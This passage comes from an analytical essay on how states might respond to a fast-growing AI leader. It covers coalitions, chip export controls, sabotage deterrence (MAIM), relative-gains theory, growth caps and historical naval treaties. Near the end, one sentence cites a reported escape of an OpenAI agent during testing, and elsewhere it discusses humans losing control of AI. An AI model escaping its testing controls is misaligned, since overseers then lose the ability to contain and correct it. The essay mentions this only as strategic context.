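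Denial means withholding something the leader needs to grow. US restrictions on exports of advanced AI chips to China, in place since October 2022, offer some evidence of how well this works. Chinese developers have far less computing power than the leading American ones, yet in spring 2026 their models were only months behind. In January 2025 one of them, DeepSeek, surprised senior American officials with its R1 model, which cost much less to develop than American models. Its developers credited better algorithms, among other things, according to AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025).

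So a shortage of chips has probably limited the number of AI systems Chinese companies can run more than the quality of their best model. The effect of the controls is hard to isolate because nobody knows how far behind Chinese developers would have been without them.

These controls also differ from those in the example because the leader is restricting a follower, not the reverse. To deny chips to an American leader, a coalition would need the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, which control essential steps in chipmaking and rely heavily on the United States for their security. A leader cut off from new chips would still have its old ones and could keep improving its software, so its growth would slow but not stop. In Sytsma's simulations, such restrictions mostly failed when the leader's technological advantage was already widening by itself.

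### Why members hold back

Every follower benefits if the leader is stopped, but only those that confront it bear the burden. In the example, the smallest actor can stay out for half a year while the other two remain ahead of the leader. If it joins then, the three still have 16 months before the leader overtakes them. The temptation to stay out grows with the number of followers. If the same 60 units belonged to ten actors with 6 each, any three could stay out and the rest would still outweigh the leader by 42 to 40. Each of the ten could hope to be one of those three, but if four stayed out, the coalition would be too weak from the start.

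The leader can also give a member resources to stay out of the coalition. Suppose it gives the smallest actor 10 units, two thirds of what that actor already has. That leaves the leader with 30 units against two opponents with a combined 45. It catches up with them in 1.9 years, the same time it would have needed against all three. If it gives less, it catches up sooner. The leader may not have to give up anything, because it can instead offer access to its AI, which it would keep.

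Joining the leader outright is riskier. The leader and the smallest actor have 55 units between them and could immediately take everything from the other two. In the static model, the smallest actor should agree only if the leader ends up with no more than half of all units, so the smallest actor would have to demand 35 of the 45 captured units. But each would then have 50, and the leader would become predominant as soon as it grew. An actor that looks ahead should therefore refuse even this generous offer, unless it expects the leader to win anyway.

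Whether an actor balances against a stronger one or joins it (bandwagoning) also depends on how allies divide their gains. Krainin's *Multilateral War Bargaining* studies alliances among three players and finds that a stronger ally makes threats against the outsider more effective but demands a larger share of the proceeds. The follower with 25 units is such an ally. There is no coalition without it, so it can demand a correspondingly large share.

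That follower could also become the next threat. If the coalition defeated the leader and divided its resources in proportion to its own members' strength, the largest member would hold 41.7 percent of all resources, a bigger share than the leader had. If that member also acquired the leader's methods and began to grow at 30 percent a year, it would outweigh the other two combined in about 19 months. The smaller members therefore have reason to hesitate before helping to defeat the leader, and they may prefer to slow its growth instead.

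The last obstacle is that the leader's progress may be hidden. If the others think the leader is growing at 15 percent a year, they will believe they have four and a half years to act. If it is really growing at 30 percent and they find out after 18 months, they have five months left. A coalition that has planned around the longer deadline can't easily speed up.

### Can many countries keep the peace?

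Most bargaining models have only two sides, and adding more can make agreement harder. Gallop (2016) finds that when more than two actors are in a dispute, their preferences may differ so much that no settlement would dissuade all of them from fighting. In Krainin's three-player model, by contrast, war never happens, but the players' strengths are fixed and known to all of them.

*War and Stability in Dynamic International Systems* (Krainin and Wiseman, 2016) models any number of countries whose strength can change. A country's military strength depends partly on chance and partly on how much it consumes, so what it gets from a settlement today affects what it can demand later. Even though every country is fully informed, war is inevitable in this model and quickly spreads through the whole network if the countries are patient enough, meaning that they value the future almost as much as the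 present.

One way to understand this is that a peaceful settlement lasts only as long as the balance of strength behind it, while eliminating a rival is permanent. The more a country cares about the distant future, the more that permanent gain is worth compared with the damage from fighting.

Real governments have limited patience. Krainin and Wiseman find that peace among such governments is easier to sustain when the countries have equal military strength or when some mechanism preserves existing inequalities. Having more countries doesn't consistently help or hurt, which counts against the hope that having many AI powers would in itself make the world safer.

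Compound growth undermines both conditions. If four actors start with 25 units each and one grows at 30 percent a year while the others grow at 5 percent, it outweighs the other three combined in just over five years. Starting equal delays the others' deadline but does not remove it. Preserving an existing inequality is just as hard. In the original example, the leader would gain 12 units in the first year and have to hand over 6 of them to keep its share at 40 percent. It would have to give up half its gain every year after that. A treaty that fixed today's borders or arsenals would not hold the leader's share constant, because the inequality would keep growing under the treaty.

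### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

Unlike the other strategies, sabotage doesn't require a coalition that outweighs the leader. A single weaker state might be able to disrupt a leading AI project, perhaps even after the leader controls more than half of all resources.

In their 2025 proposal, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang expect that superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds humans in nearly all cognitive tasks, would let a state that alone controlled it dominate other states, perhaps by undermining their nuclear deterrents. Rendall and colleagues describe the same prospect as a change from anarchy to hierarchy in international relations. Hendrycks and his co-authors expect that rivals, unable to trust promises of restraint, would threaten to disable any project that came close to superintelligence. They call this situation mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM.

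The name MAIM echoes mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which each side can destroy the other even after being attacked. Nuclear deterrence threatens punishment after an attack, whereas MAIM threatens to stop a project before it succeeds. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) compares MAIM to American action against Iran's nuclear program. It argues that MAIM needs neither certain retaliation nor public proof of who was responsible, because a project that might be disabled is a worse investment whoever disables it.

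The proposal is for governments to agree in advance on how they would escalate, starting with minor disruption, rather than simply start attacking each other. They would also keep discussing what each would find intolerable and gradually introduce inspections. The main red line would be a project in which AI systems develop the next generation of AI without human involvement. The hope is that this arrangement would hold for some years, until states could move to limits they can verify.

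Rehman and two colleagues at RAND argue in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (2025) that a state that gives up its AI project loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged, so the threat of sabotage gives it little reason to stop. If success is worth 100 to the leader, and stopping and being stopped are both worth nothing, the leader will go ahead even with only a 1 percent chance of success.

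Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a racing state would have to spend heavily on protection and might switch to less threatening methods. In the example, if a state that accepts limits can still expect 20 from safer kinds of AI, it will accept them once it thinks the chance of sabotage is above 80 percent. If sabotage would also leave it 30 worse off than it is now, the threshold falls to 62 percent. Threats therefore work much better when they come with an acceptable alternative, but the sabotage still has to be quite likely to succeed.

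Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, thinks neither the United States nor China could strike hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja consider AI projects highly vulnerable because they need huge, conspicuous data centers, have weak security and depend on fragile supply chains. These views partly concern different tasks. It would be extremely hard to disable a country's whole AI industry, but easier to delay its most advanced project. The project could later resume, however, and the leader would meanwhile have strong reasons to disperse and protect it.

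The AI Frontiers critique concentrates on what rivals could observe. They can see each other's chips and data centers but not a better algorithm, which may matter as much. Several companies at many sites may be working on advanced AI at once, and a breakthrough could come faster than intelligence agencies can report it. Spying to monitor a rival also looks the same as spying to steal its methods. Each state would have good reason to spread false information that understates its progress.

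Poor information would cause frequent false alarms even if intelligence agencies were quite good. Suppose one in 20 major projects is a real bid for dominance, and analysts recognize 90 percent of these but mistake 10 percent of the harmless ones for bids. Only about a third of their alarms would be correct. A government that attacked on every alarm would usually hit a harmless project, but waiting for more evidence would use up the time it had left to act.

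*How fast the red line leads to dominance.* David Abecassis, another critic, suggests that self-improving AI could reach superintelligence in days or weeks, before anyone could respond. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections give months or years, and that inspections could support earlier red lines. They also argue that red lines needn't be precise, since nobody has specified exactly which cyberattack on the American power grid would bring a nuclear response. That comparison is weaker than it seems, because everyone would notice if the grid went down, while rivals may disagree about whether a company has removed the last humans from its research.

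*Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that deterrence also requires the people deciding on AI projects to already believe that sabotage or war is a serious risk. A company or government department that doesn't recognize this risk could cross a red line by accident. The paper weighs this drawback against those of an unrestrained race, which also raises the risk of escalation.

Rehman and colleagues go further and predict a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror," with each side watching the other for ambiguous signs. Hendrycks and Khoja say the race itself creates these dangers, with or without MAIM. They are right that a frightened state could attack without a doctrine. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) suggests that states may drift into mutual threats of sabotage by default. But a public commitment to act would make it more embarrassing for a government to hold back when its information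 is poor, so MAIM could add to the danger as well as organize it.

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) find only three cases in which a state could race for superintelligence without a serious risk of attack: its rivals don't understand what is at stake, the project is secret, or the rivals think they can win. The first case conflicts with the usual reason for racing, and they consider secrecy unlikely at the necessary scale. Compounding growth removes the third. A rival a few months behind has some hope of winning, but it loses that hope as the gap widens and may then see sabotage as its last chance.

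Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive through many small steps and at different times in different fields, so there will be no single moment when one actor could gain total dominance. He recommends that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects. He also wants them to improve their intelligence gathering, keep investing and, above all, make their societies and AI systems harder to damage. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also puts resilience ahead of winning the AI race or slowing it.

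Resilience would make falling behind less dangerous and a surprise attack less tempting, and it needs little cooperation from the leader. But it would not narrow the gap, and gradual progress may still be too fast to be safe. The leader in the opening example never makes a sudden leap, yet it overtakes everyone else combined in less than two years.

### Nuclear powers and middle powers

The deadline matters less to a state with a secure nuclear arsenal. In his chapter in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Fearon points to North Korea, which has a tiny economy and a population 7 percent the size of America's but is quite safe from invasion. He compares conflicts between major powers before nuclear weapons to wrestling matches, decided by size and strength, and conflicts between nuclear powers to auctions, which the side willing to run the greater risk of nuclear war can win. A country can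 therefore resist a leading power with a much larger economy if it cares more about surviving than the leading power cares about conquering it.

If Fearon is right, nuclear-armed followers don't need a coalition to survive. That makes war less likely, but it also gives them less reason to take risks on behalf of countries without nuclear weapons.

Those countries are mostly middle powers, which are too small to compete for the lead in AI and can't force a superpower to stop. Their position would be worst if AI came to do most AI research. The best AI would then also improve fastest, and a race between superpowers could end in one state's dominance, in humans losing control of AI, or in a major war started by the side that was falling behind. Such a war becomes more likely when the leader's progress is easy to see or predict, because the follower can then tell that waiting will only weaken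 its position. Better monitoring would reduce false alarms, but it could also confirm the follower's vague fears and give it a definite reason to attack.

A middle power could ally itself with one of the superpowers and hope to share in its success. This works only if the superpower wins, keeps control of its AI, and avoids a devastating war on the way. If the chances were 50, 70 and 70 percent, each given the ones before it, all three would happen about a quarter of the time. Even then, the middle power could not hold the superpower to any promise. This is the commitment problem again, with the strongest possible rising power.

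Middle powers have more influence if they act together and early. Some of them control steps in the chip supply chain that no superpower can quickly replace, which gives them more influence than their share of world output would imply. They also have customers, electricity and sites for data centers. Their influence would shrink if a superpower learned to make everything itself, or if companies based in a superpower came to run large parts of middle powers' economies. If AI progress stalled before AI could automate research, the outcome would depend on many more things, and middle powers would have longer to use their influence.

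### When blocking growth causes the war

Denying a growing state resources can give it a reason to fight, even though denial looks like a peaceful alternative to attack. In *An Economic Theory of War*, Monteiro and Debs (2018) study a hegemon that controls resources a weaker challenger needs. The hegemon fears that the challenger will become dangerous as it grows. The commitment problem here lies with the stronger side, because the hegemon cannot bind itself not to exploit its position.

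In the model, the challenger decides how much to invest, and the two sides then bargain over what it has produced. The hegemon offers only as much as the challenger could expect from a war, so a challenger with a 20 percent chance of winning keeps roughly a fifth of its output. It therefore invests far less than it would if it could keep everything, and potential growth is lost even when the two sides avoid war.

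Suppose an investment of I units produces 20√I units of output. A state that kept all of its output would invest 100 and produce 200, for a net gain of 100. With two periods, war follows when

δ × growth lost > (1 + δ) × cost of war to both sides in each period

where δ is again the discount factor. The left side covers only the second period, because the first period's investment is complete before the sides decide whether to fight. The table uses δ = 0.96.

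| Challenger's chance of winning | Investment | Net gain | Growth lost | War if it costs both sides together less than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4 | 36 | 64 | 31 per period |
| 40% | 16 | 64 | 36 | 18 per period |
| 60% | 36 | 84 | 16 | 8 per period |

The condition for war is easier to meet when the challenger is weaker. Weakness lowers its chance of victory, but it also makes peace worth less to it, because a state that can't threaten war can't protect what it produces. In the earlier bargaining models a rising state should always wait, but here it may fight while it is still weak and rising, because victory would free it to grow much faster.

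Monteiro and Debs apply the theory to the Second World War. Germany's economy was 43 percent as large as the American economy in 1938, up from 31 percent in 1929, and Japan's was 23 percent as large in 1940, up from 15. Both rising powers went to war with a far larger country in 1941. Japan bought much of its oil from the United States. On July 24, 1941, it began to advance into Southeast Asia to secure its own resources, and the next day the United States cut off all oil sales. Japan attacked Pearl Harbor less than five months later.

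Lee's list of power shifts has Japan declining relative to the United States in these years. The disagreement probably comes from the starting date. Lee starts in 1933, near the bottom of the Depression, after which the American economy recovered strongly. Monteiro and Debs start in 1929, before the American collapse. A theory about how states react to rising or declining should not depend on the choice of starting year, but Japanese leaders in 1941 were running out of oil, which was a more immediate concern than either trend.

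The Japanese case supports the idea that an embargo can lead to war, but the embargo was a response to conquest, not just to growth. Japan might have kept its oil by giving up its expansion. The German case is weaker. Roosevelt called in 1937 for a "quarantine" of aggressors, and Hitler took this as a sign that the United States would use economic pressure against him, but the quarantine never happened. Hitler had planned to conquer eastern Europe since the 1920s, and by December 1941 the United States was already arming his enemies. Monteiro and Debs claim only that economic motives were among the causes.

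The model covers one state blocking another, but a coalition could be in the hegemon's position. In the opening example, the three followers together have 60 percent of resources and the leader has 40. If the leader's chance of winning matched its share, it would be in the middle row of the table. Cutting off the leader's supply of chips would remove its usual reason to wait, and it might fight or seize what it needed. A milder denial would reduce this risk but gain the coalition less time.

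Monteiro and Debs think such wars are less likely when the weaker state has a large economic sphere of its own, as the United States had in the Americas when it overtook Britain. They think trade rules that discourage states from singling out one country also help. In 2018 they judged that China's membership of the World Trade Organization, together with nuclear weapons, made its economic relations with the United States a force for peace, as long as those conditions lasted. In 2022 the United States began to restrict China's access to advanced chips. The restrictions cover a much smaller share of China's needs than the oil embargo did of Japan's, and China has responded partly by building up its own chip industry. If China made its own chips, it would have less reason to fight over them, but the United States would have lost its main means of slowing China down.

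## Does compounding make states refuse deals that benefit both?

Limits on chip sales to China cost both American and Chinese companies money. A government may accept that loss because it cares about relative gains, meaning how much it gains from a deal compared with the other side. Compounding seems to strengthen this motive, since a rival that grows slightly faster every year eventually gets far ahead. But the state that refuses the deal also gives up some of its own growth, and that loss compounds too.

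### How much does a state mind its rival's gains?

The political scientist Kenneth Waltz wrote that insecure states have to ask "Who will gain more?" and not whether both will gain. If one side gets twice as much as the other, it may use the difference to damage or destroy its partner. Grieco (1988), in *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation*, used this idea against scholars who thought the main obstacle to cooperation was cheating. In his account, a state may refuse a deal that everyone would keep. He put the argument into a formula:

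U = V − k(W − V)

Here U is how much the state values the deal, V is its own gain and W is its partner's gain. The sensitivity coefficient, k, is how much the state minds each unit by which its partner gains more than it does. If V is 4 and W is 6, then U is 4 − 2k, so the state refuses if k is above 2. In general, it refuses a profitable deal that favors its partner if k is above V/(W − V).

According to Knowt's *Anarchy and Cooperation Among Nations*, a set of study notes on Grieco's work, k is lower between long-term allies that face a common enemy. It is higher if a state is in decline or if its partner could easily convert the gains into military strength.

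The formula goes further than Grieco intended. He thought that all states fear falling behind but don't necessarily want to get ahead. Yet with k = 1, a state would accept a loss of 1 to make its partner lose 3.

Grieco tested his argument on trade rules that the United States and the European Community (EC) applied in the 1980s. The EC cooperated well on customs valuation, where it was satisfied with its relative gains. It resisted the rules on government purchasing and technical standards, where it stood to gain but expected the United States to gain more. This pattern fits his argument, but European companies that feared American competition would have wanted the EC to resist anyway.

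### Snidal: more states, less concern

In *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, Snidal (1991) agreed that relative gains impede cooperation between two states, but found that the effect weakens as the number of states rises. Suppose states A and B have 100 units each, and a deal adds 4 to A and 6 to B. If there are no other states, A's share of the total falls from 50 to 49.5 percent. If a third state, C, has 100 units and stays outside the deal, A's share rises from 33.3 to 33.5 percent. If A refuses, B may make the same deal with C, which would reduce A's share to 32.3 percent.

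The effect also depends on the absolute payoffs. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by breaking an agreement, whatever the other does. Cheating brings a profit and a lead over the victim, so a concern for relative gains makes it more tempting. But suppose two states gain 4 each by using the same technical standard and nothing by using different ones. A state that abandons the standard loses as much as its partner, so it gets no lead. Snidal found that relative gains matter much less when the absolute payoffs don't already form a prisoner's dilemma.

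In *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation* (Grieco, Powell and Snidal, 1993), Grieco objected that Snidal's assumptions let him avoid the realist argument, and Snidal replied with a further proof that the number of states matters.

Even if Snidal is right, weaker concern about relative gains can hurt the states involved. Suppose a leader has 40 units and three followers have 20 each. The leader offers each follower a deal that adds 2 units to the follower and 5 to the leader. A follower that accepts alone raises its share of the total from 20 to 20.6 percent. If the other two have already accepted, the third raises its share from 17.5 to 18.2 percent by accepting. Each follower therefore gains share by accepting, whatever the others do. But if all three accept, each follower's share falls from 20 to 18.2 percent, and the leader's rises from 40 to 45 percent.

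### Powell: a reason instead of a preference

Powell, who later developed the bargaining models of preventive war, gave a different reply in 1991. In his model, states care only about their own gains. But a state that gains more today may be able to use force against its partner tomorrow, so the partner has to consider both sides' gains. Game Theory 101's *The Relative Gains Problem* explains that a state can spend the wealth from trade on schools or on weapons, so a very unequal trade deal can be worse than no deal for the state that gains less. This reason for refusing disappears if states would lose more than they gained by using force.

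Powell's version explains why k should vary, which Grieco's formula does not. It fits Grieco's own evidence less well, because the United States and most EC members were allies with no reason to fear war with each other. Grieco argued that Powell had left out other important reasons why states care about relative gains.

*'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* (2024) draws on Powell to argue that the choice between absolute and relative gains is misleading. When China and India reaffirmed their disputed border in 1993, China kept what it had and India got less than it wanted. Any benefits from better relations came later and did not change that division. On this view, a trade deal is dangerous if it will affect how the two sides later divide something like territory.

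### What compounding adds

Suppose two economies start at 100 and would both grow at 2 percent a year without a deal. A deal that brings a one-time gain of 4 to the first and 6 to the second puts the second 1.9 percent ahead, and the lead stays at 1.9 percent if both then grow at the same rate. A deal that instead raises their growth rates by 1 and 2 percentage points gives the second the same lead in less than two years. After 30 years the lead is 35 percent, because e^(0.01 × 30) is 1.35.

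| Deal | State that gains less, year 30 | Rival, year 30 | Rival's lead | State refuses if k is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 182 | 182 | None | – |
| 4 and 6 units, once | 190 | 193 | 1.9% | 2.0 |
| 1 and 1.5 points of growth | 246 | 286 | 16% | 1.6 |
| 1 and 2 points of growth | 246 | 332 | 35% | 0.74 |

The contrast between 1.9 and 35 percent slightly exaggerates the effect of compounding, because the growth deal also divides the gains less equally. If it divided them two to three, as the one-off deal does, the lead would be 16 percent. Refusing would also mean giving up a large gain, since under either growth deal the state that gains less is still 35 percent richer in year 30 than it would be without a deal.

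By Powell's reasoning, whether the lead would matter depends on how much war would destroy. As in the earlier bargaining examples, suppose each side's chance of winning a war equals its share of their combined resources, and the two sides now split the pie evenly. After the one-off deal, the rival could use the threat of war to demand more than half only if war would destroy less than 1 percent of the pie. After the deal that adds 1 and 2 points of growth, it could eventually do so if war would destroy less than half.

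| Share of the pie that war destroys | Years until the rival can demand more than half |
|---|---|
| 5% | 11 |
| 10% | 22 |
| 20% | 51 |
| 50% or more | Never |

A government that rarely plans more than ten years ahead could accept this deal even if war would destroy fairly little of the pie. But if AI raised the two growth rates by 10 and 20 percentage points, the waits would be a tenth as long. A rival could then demand more after about five years, even if war would destroy 20 percent of the pie.

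### Which AI deals raise the other side's growth?

| Deal | What the supplier gains | What the other side gains |
|---|---|---|
| Chip sales | Revenue from each sale | Computing power for research until the chips are obsolete |
| Access to models | Revenue while access lasts | Faster research, and outputs for training its own models |
| Shared research | The other side's findings, if both share | Methods it can keep using and build on |
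| Joint safety work | Less danger from accidents | Less danger from accidents, and sometimes more useful models |

**Chip sales.** Buying a single batch of chips is closer to a one-off gain than a lasting increase in growth. If a country's computing power doubles every year anyway, a purchase that adds 50% puts it seven months ahead of where it would have been. If nothing else changes, it stays seven months ahead. Its growth rate rises if sales continue at an increasing rate, or if the extra research speeds up later research.

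The United States approved exports of 879,000 advanced chips for Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026, according to Reuters' *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026). Companies had asked to sell 3.4 million. The records list the 879,000 chips as approved, not shipped, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). Nvidia stopped shipping its licensed chips to China in November, after selling $2.4 billion worth in the latest quarter, according to Betz's *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* (2026).

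The US government wanted a share of the revenue, which President Trump put at 25 percent in a post quoted by ArcaMax. It was therefore willing to take a one-off payment for chips that could speed up its main rival's research, which counts against the idea that compounding makes states refuse such deals. But the government approved only about a quarter of the chips that companies wanted to sell. It also required exporters to show that sales would not reduce chip production for American customers, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia’s H200* (2026).

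Many in Congress wanted tighter limits. In January a House committee voted 42 to 2 for a bill that would let Congress block chip exports and would ban sales of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips to China for two years (Axios, *Bill to curb chip sales to China advances out of committee*, 2026). The committee's chairman, Brian Mast, gave a reason explicitly about growth, saying that advanced chips shape "whose AI can improve faster, and whose can't" (House Foreign Affairs Committee, *Chairman Mast, HFAC Advances Chip Security Act*). David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, opposed the January bill and endorsed a post saying that it would limit the president's ability to position the United States against China. Even leaders of the same party, such as Mast and Trump, don't share a single value of k.

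Refusing to sell may also fail to slow the rival. Asia Times (2026) describes a consensus in China that more restrictions will push Chinese companies towards self-sufficiency. If that is right, a refusal slows China's AI research now but speeds up its chip industry, so it could widen or narrow the growth-rate gap in the long run.

Access to the leader's newest model speeds up a follower's research, as METR's experiment with Fable 5 suggests, and makes distillation possible. The House Intelligence Committee's *Chairmen Crawford, Mast Statement on Joint Briefing on Tech Competition with China* (April 2026) lists distillation and remote access to American technology among China's ways of catching up.

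The Trump administration also pressed Anthropic to disable Fable 5 and another model worldwide after a hacking incident linked to China, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*. This is poor evidence of concern about relative gains, because the administration was responding to an attack and a worldwide shutdown would hurt American users and allies as well as China.

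**Shared research.** Shared methods can raise a follower's growth for longer than a batch of chips can, because methods don't wear out and researchers can build on them. Anthropic's decision to withhold information that could help other developers is consistent with this, though Anthropic is a company, not a state. China, by contrast, announced AI partnerships with 28 countries in July 2026, most of them in the Global South. We would expect this from Snidal's argument, since China and its partners can all gain on countries outside the deal.

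In September 2026, the United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents (Wu, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, 2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that the dialogue had begun, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik (*US, China Launch New AI Dialogue*, 2026).

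An incident channel doesn't make either side's AI improve faster, so the relative-gains argument gives neither a reason to refuse it. But both sides also give up very little by setting one up, so their agreement is a weak test of that argument. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* says the talks still need to address other topics, including China's access to American models and the relationship between the dialogue and chip controls. The two governments may disagree more about those.

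Their stated reasons also differ from the theory's. In May, a Chinese spokesperson said the two leading AI powers need to work together to promote AI's development (Zhu 2026, *Sino-US cooperation on AI on the table*). Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* suggests that in earlier talks China mainly wanted to stabilize relations, while the United States wanted to manage security risks. A government that expects better relations to bring other benefits may accept a deal that looks unequal on its own.

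### When the argument fails

A deal that raises both growth rates by the same number of points leaves the ratio between two economies unchanged, so concern about relative position gives neither a reason to refuse it. An unequal deal can become acceptable if the side that gains more compensates the other. Grieco mentions the subsidies that helped attract Italy and Ireland to the European Monetary System. After the one-off deal of 4 and 6, a single payment of 1 unit makes the two sides equal. After the deal that adds 1 and 2 points of growth, the payment needed to equalize yearly income rises from about 0.5 in the first year to 43 in year 30. The state that gains less would have to trust an ever stronger rival to keep paying, so the two states face a commitment problem as well as the question of how to share the returns.

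Gains also matter less if a state can't turn them into military force. If Fearon is right that nuclear weapons protect even a much weaker country, Powell's reason for refusing a deal mostly disappears between nuclear powers. But leaders may still worry about economic influence. Mast wants to keep powerful American AI from strengthening China's economy as well as its military, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Chip Sale Limits to China Is Top Priority for House Chair* (2026).

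A shared danger can outweigh the rivalry. Suppose two countries with equal resources and growth rates face a 2 percent chance each year of a disaster that would destroy both. Joint safety work would halve that chance but make one country grow 1 percentage point faster than the other. Over 30 years, the chance of avoiding the disaster would rise from 54.5 to 74 percent, but the slower country would end up with 42.6 percent of their combined resources instead of 50 percent. Counting a disaster as zero, its expected share would still rise from 27.3 to 31.5 percent, so its government should accept the deal even if it cared only about its share.

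In practice, governments may not agree that the danger is this large. Each may also hope to benefit from the other's safety work without sharing its own. A project summary on CORDIS, the European Union's research database, argues that Snidal's optimistic result fails for public goods, which benefit everyone whether or not they contribute. Safer AI is partly a public good. Tsinghua CISS, a research center in Beijing, warns that strategic competition could overshadow the US-China dialogue, but thinks the reported escape of an OpenAI agent during testing has made regular communication more important.

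## Can an agreement limit the rate of growth instead of the amount held?

Rivals that fear unequal gains could agree on a rate cap, which limits how fast each side may build something up rather than how much it may hold. A cap that rivals trusted would remove the commitment problem, because a state that stopped rising could not later demand better terms. But most arms treaties have limited amounts, and the few attempts to limit rates were short-lived or failed.

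### Why a state might agree to rise more slowly

A rising state that fears a preventive war could give up some of its future strength. Most bargaining models rule this out by assuming that the shift in power happens by itself. *Bargaining over power* (Chadefaux, 2011) models two states that can bargain over resources as well as territory. Both states value territory, but resources such as troops and ships matter only because each state's share of them determines its chance of winning a war. The model has two periods and complete information, meaning that each state knows the other's strength, costs and aims.

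Chadefaux proves that war never happens in this model, however large or fast the shift would otherwise be. He does so by finding an offer that both states prefer to war, in which they keep their current shares of resources and divide the territory in proportion to their current chances of winning.

For example, suppose the rising state makes the offers and would have a one in three chance of winning a war now. Each side loses 0.2 once if they fight, and next period's territory is worth 0.96 times as much as this period's.

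| | Value to rising state | Value to declining state |
|---|---|---|
| War now | 0.453 | 1.107 |
| Peace with shares of resources frozen | 0.845 | 1.115 |

The declining state gets two thirds of the territory at first. In the second period it accepts 0.467 of the territory, which is what it could then expect from fighting. This deal is slightly better for the declining state than war now, and much better for the rising state. Without the freeze, the rising state's chance of winning might jump to 80 percent. It could credibly offer all of the territory now but nothing later, which is worth only 1 to the declining state, so the declining state would attack.

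A shift in power therefore can't fully explain a war. Something must also have stopped the two sides from bargaining over the shift. Chadefaux gives examples of such bargains, and includes unilateral restraint among them. In the eighteenth century the French minister Choiseul kept his rebuilt navy at two thirds the size of Britain's to avoid provoking an attack. Other bargains took from third countries. Russia's victories over Turkey alarmed Austria, so in 1772 the two powers and Prussia restored the balance by taking territory from Poland.

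Chadefaux thinks such restraint is more common than one would guess from treaties, because many states never start a build-up that they expect others to resist. This is plausible but hard to test, since states leave little evidence of build-ups they chose not to start.

### When the bargain fails

A state may be unable to give up exactly the right amount of power. Its first nuclear weapon, for example, changes its chance of winning a war all at once. If the state keeps the weapon, its rival may attack, but if it gives the weapon up, it may become the one that has to fear later demands.

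States also can't hand over knowledge, training or morale. Chadefaux replies that they can compensate by giving up material. In his formula, strength is a weighted product of material and immaterial capabilities. With equal weights, a state whose know-how doubles can keep its strength constant by halving its material. An AI developer would therefore have to give up half its chips each time its methods became twice as good.

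Bargaining is also harder when growth makes people richer and their country stronger. Chadefaux notes that China might refuse to slow its economy to reassure its neighbors. Fearon found that two states can avoid war when they bargain over something that brings both benefits and power, but Chadefaux shows that this depends on both states valuing the future equally.

For example, suppose each side has an even chance of winning now and war would reduce each side's payoff by 0.1. The rising state cares only about the present, so it will cede at most 60 percent of the territory. The declining state cares equally about the present and the later period. If holding 60 percent would leave it with a 10 percent chance of winning later, peace is worth 0.8 to it and war is worth 0.9, so it fights. A more patient rising state could cede 75 percent. If that gave the declining state a 20 percent chance of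 winning later, both would prefer peace.

A concession to one rival can also weaken a state against others. In Chadefaux's three-state model, which leaves out alliances, a state may fight a declining neighbor because reassuring that neighbor would leave the state too weak in negotiations with the other. Similarly, an AI company that slowed down to reassure a foreign government would lose ground to its domestic competitors. Leaders may also suffer politically for giving up power, and they can't guarantee that their successors will keep the agreement.

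### Battleships

Before 1914 Britain and Germany discussed limits on how fast they built warships. Germany's naval law of 1908 provided for four large ships a year until 1911 and two a year after that. From 1909 Chancellor Bethmann Hollweg offered to slow this pace without reducing the fleet's planned final size. Britain would have gained time but would eventually have faced the same fleet. In return, Germany wanted Britain to promise neutrality in a continental war. Britain refused, because France might then have had to face Germany without British help. War minister Richard Haldane's visit to Berlin in 1912 failed over the same demand. The two governments also discussed exchanging information about ships under construction, but never reached an agreement.

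In March 1912 Winston Churchill, who headed the Admiralty, proposed a naval holiday. If Germany skipped the three large ships he expected it to start in 1913, Britain would skip five. In October 1913 he offered to put off four British ships for a year if Germany put off two. German officials objected that shipyards would have to lay off workers and that other countries would keep building. A pause would also have preserved Britain's superiority, so Germany would have saved money but gained little else.

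The naval race eased somewhat even without a treaty. Chadefaux writes that both sides came to favor restraint between 1912 and 1914 because Britain had made clear that it would match whatever Germany built. They wanted to stop wasting money rather than to prevent a war.

After the First World War, the United States was the fastest-growing naval power and planned a navy "second to none." In the Washington Treaty of 1922, it accepted limits on both how fast it built ships and how much it held. The five signatories agreed to start no capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers) for ten years, with a few exceptions. They also fixed the ratio of their total tonnages at 5 each for the United States and Britain, 3 for Japan, and 1.75 each for France and Italy. By Chadefaux's count, the limits involved destroying 15 existing ships and 11 unfinished ones.

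The treaty gave nobody a right to inspect. Governments had to tell each other when they began a replacement ship and how large it would be, and they could learn more from naval attachés, newspapers and public budgets. These sources were good enough to count battleships, which took years to build in large yards, but not to check a ship's tonnage. Several Italian and Japanese cruisers exceeded the treaty's limit of 10,000 tons.

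Competition moved to cruisers because the treaty limited their size but not their number. The United States and Japan also converted unfinished capital ships into aircraft carriers, as the treaty allowed, and carriers mattered more than battleships in the Second World War.

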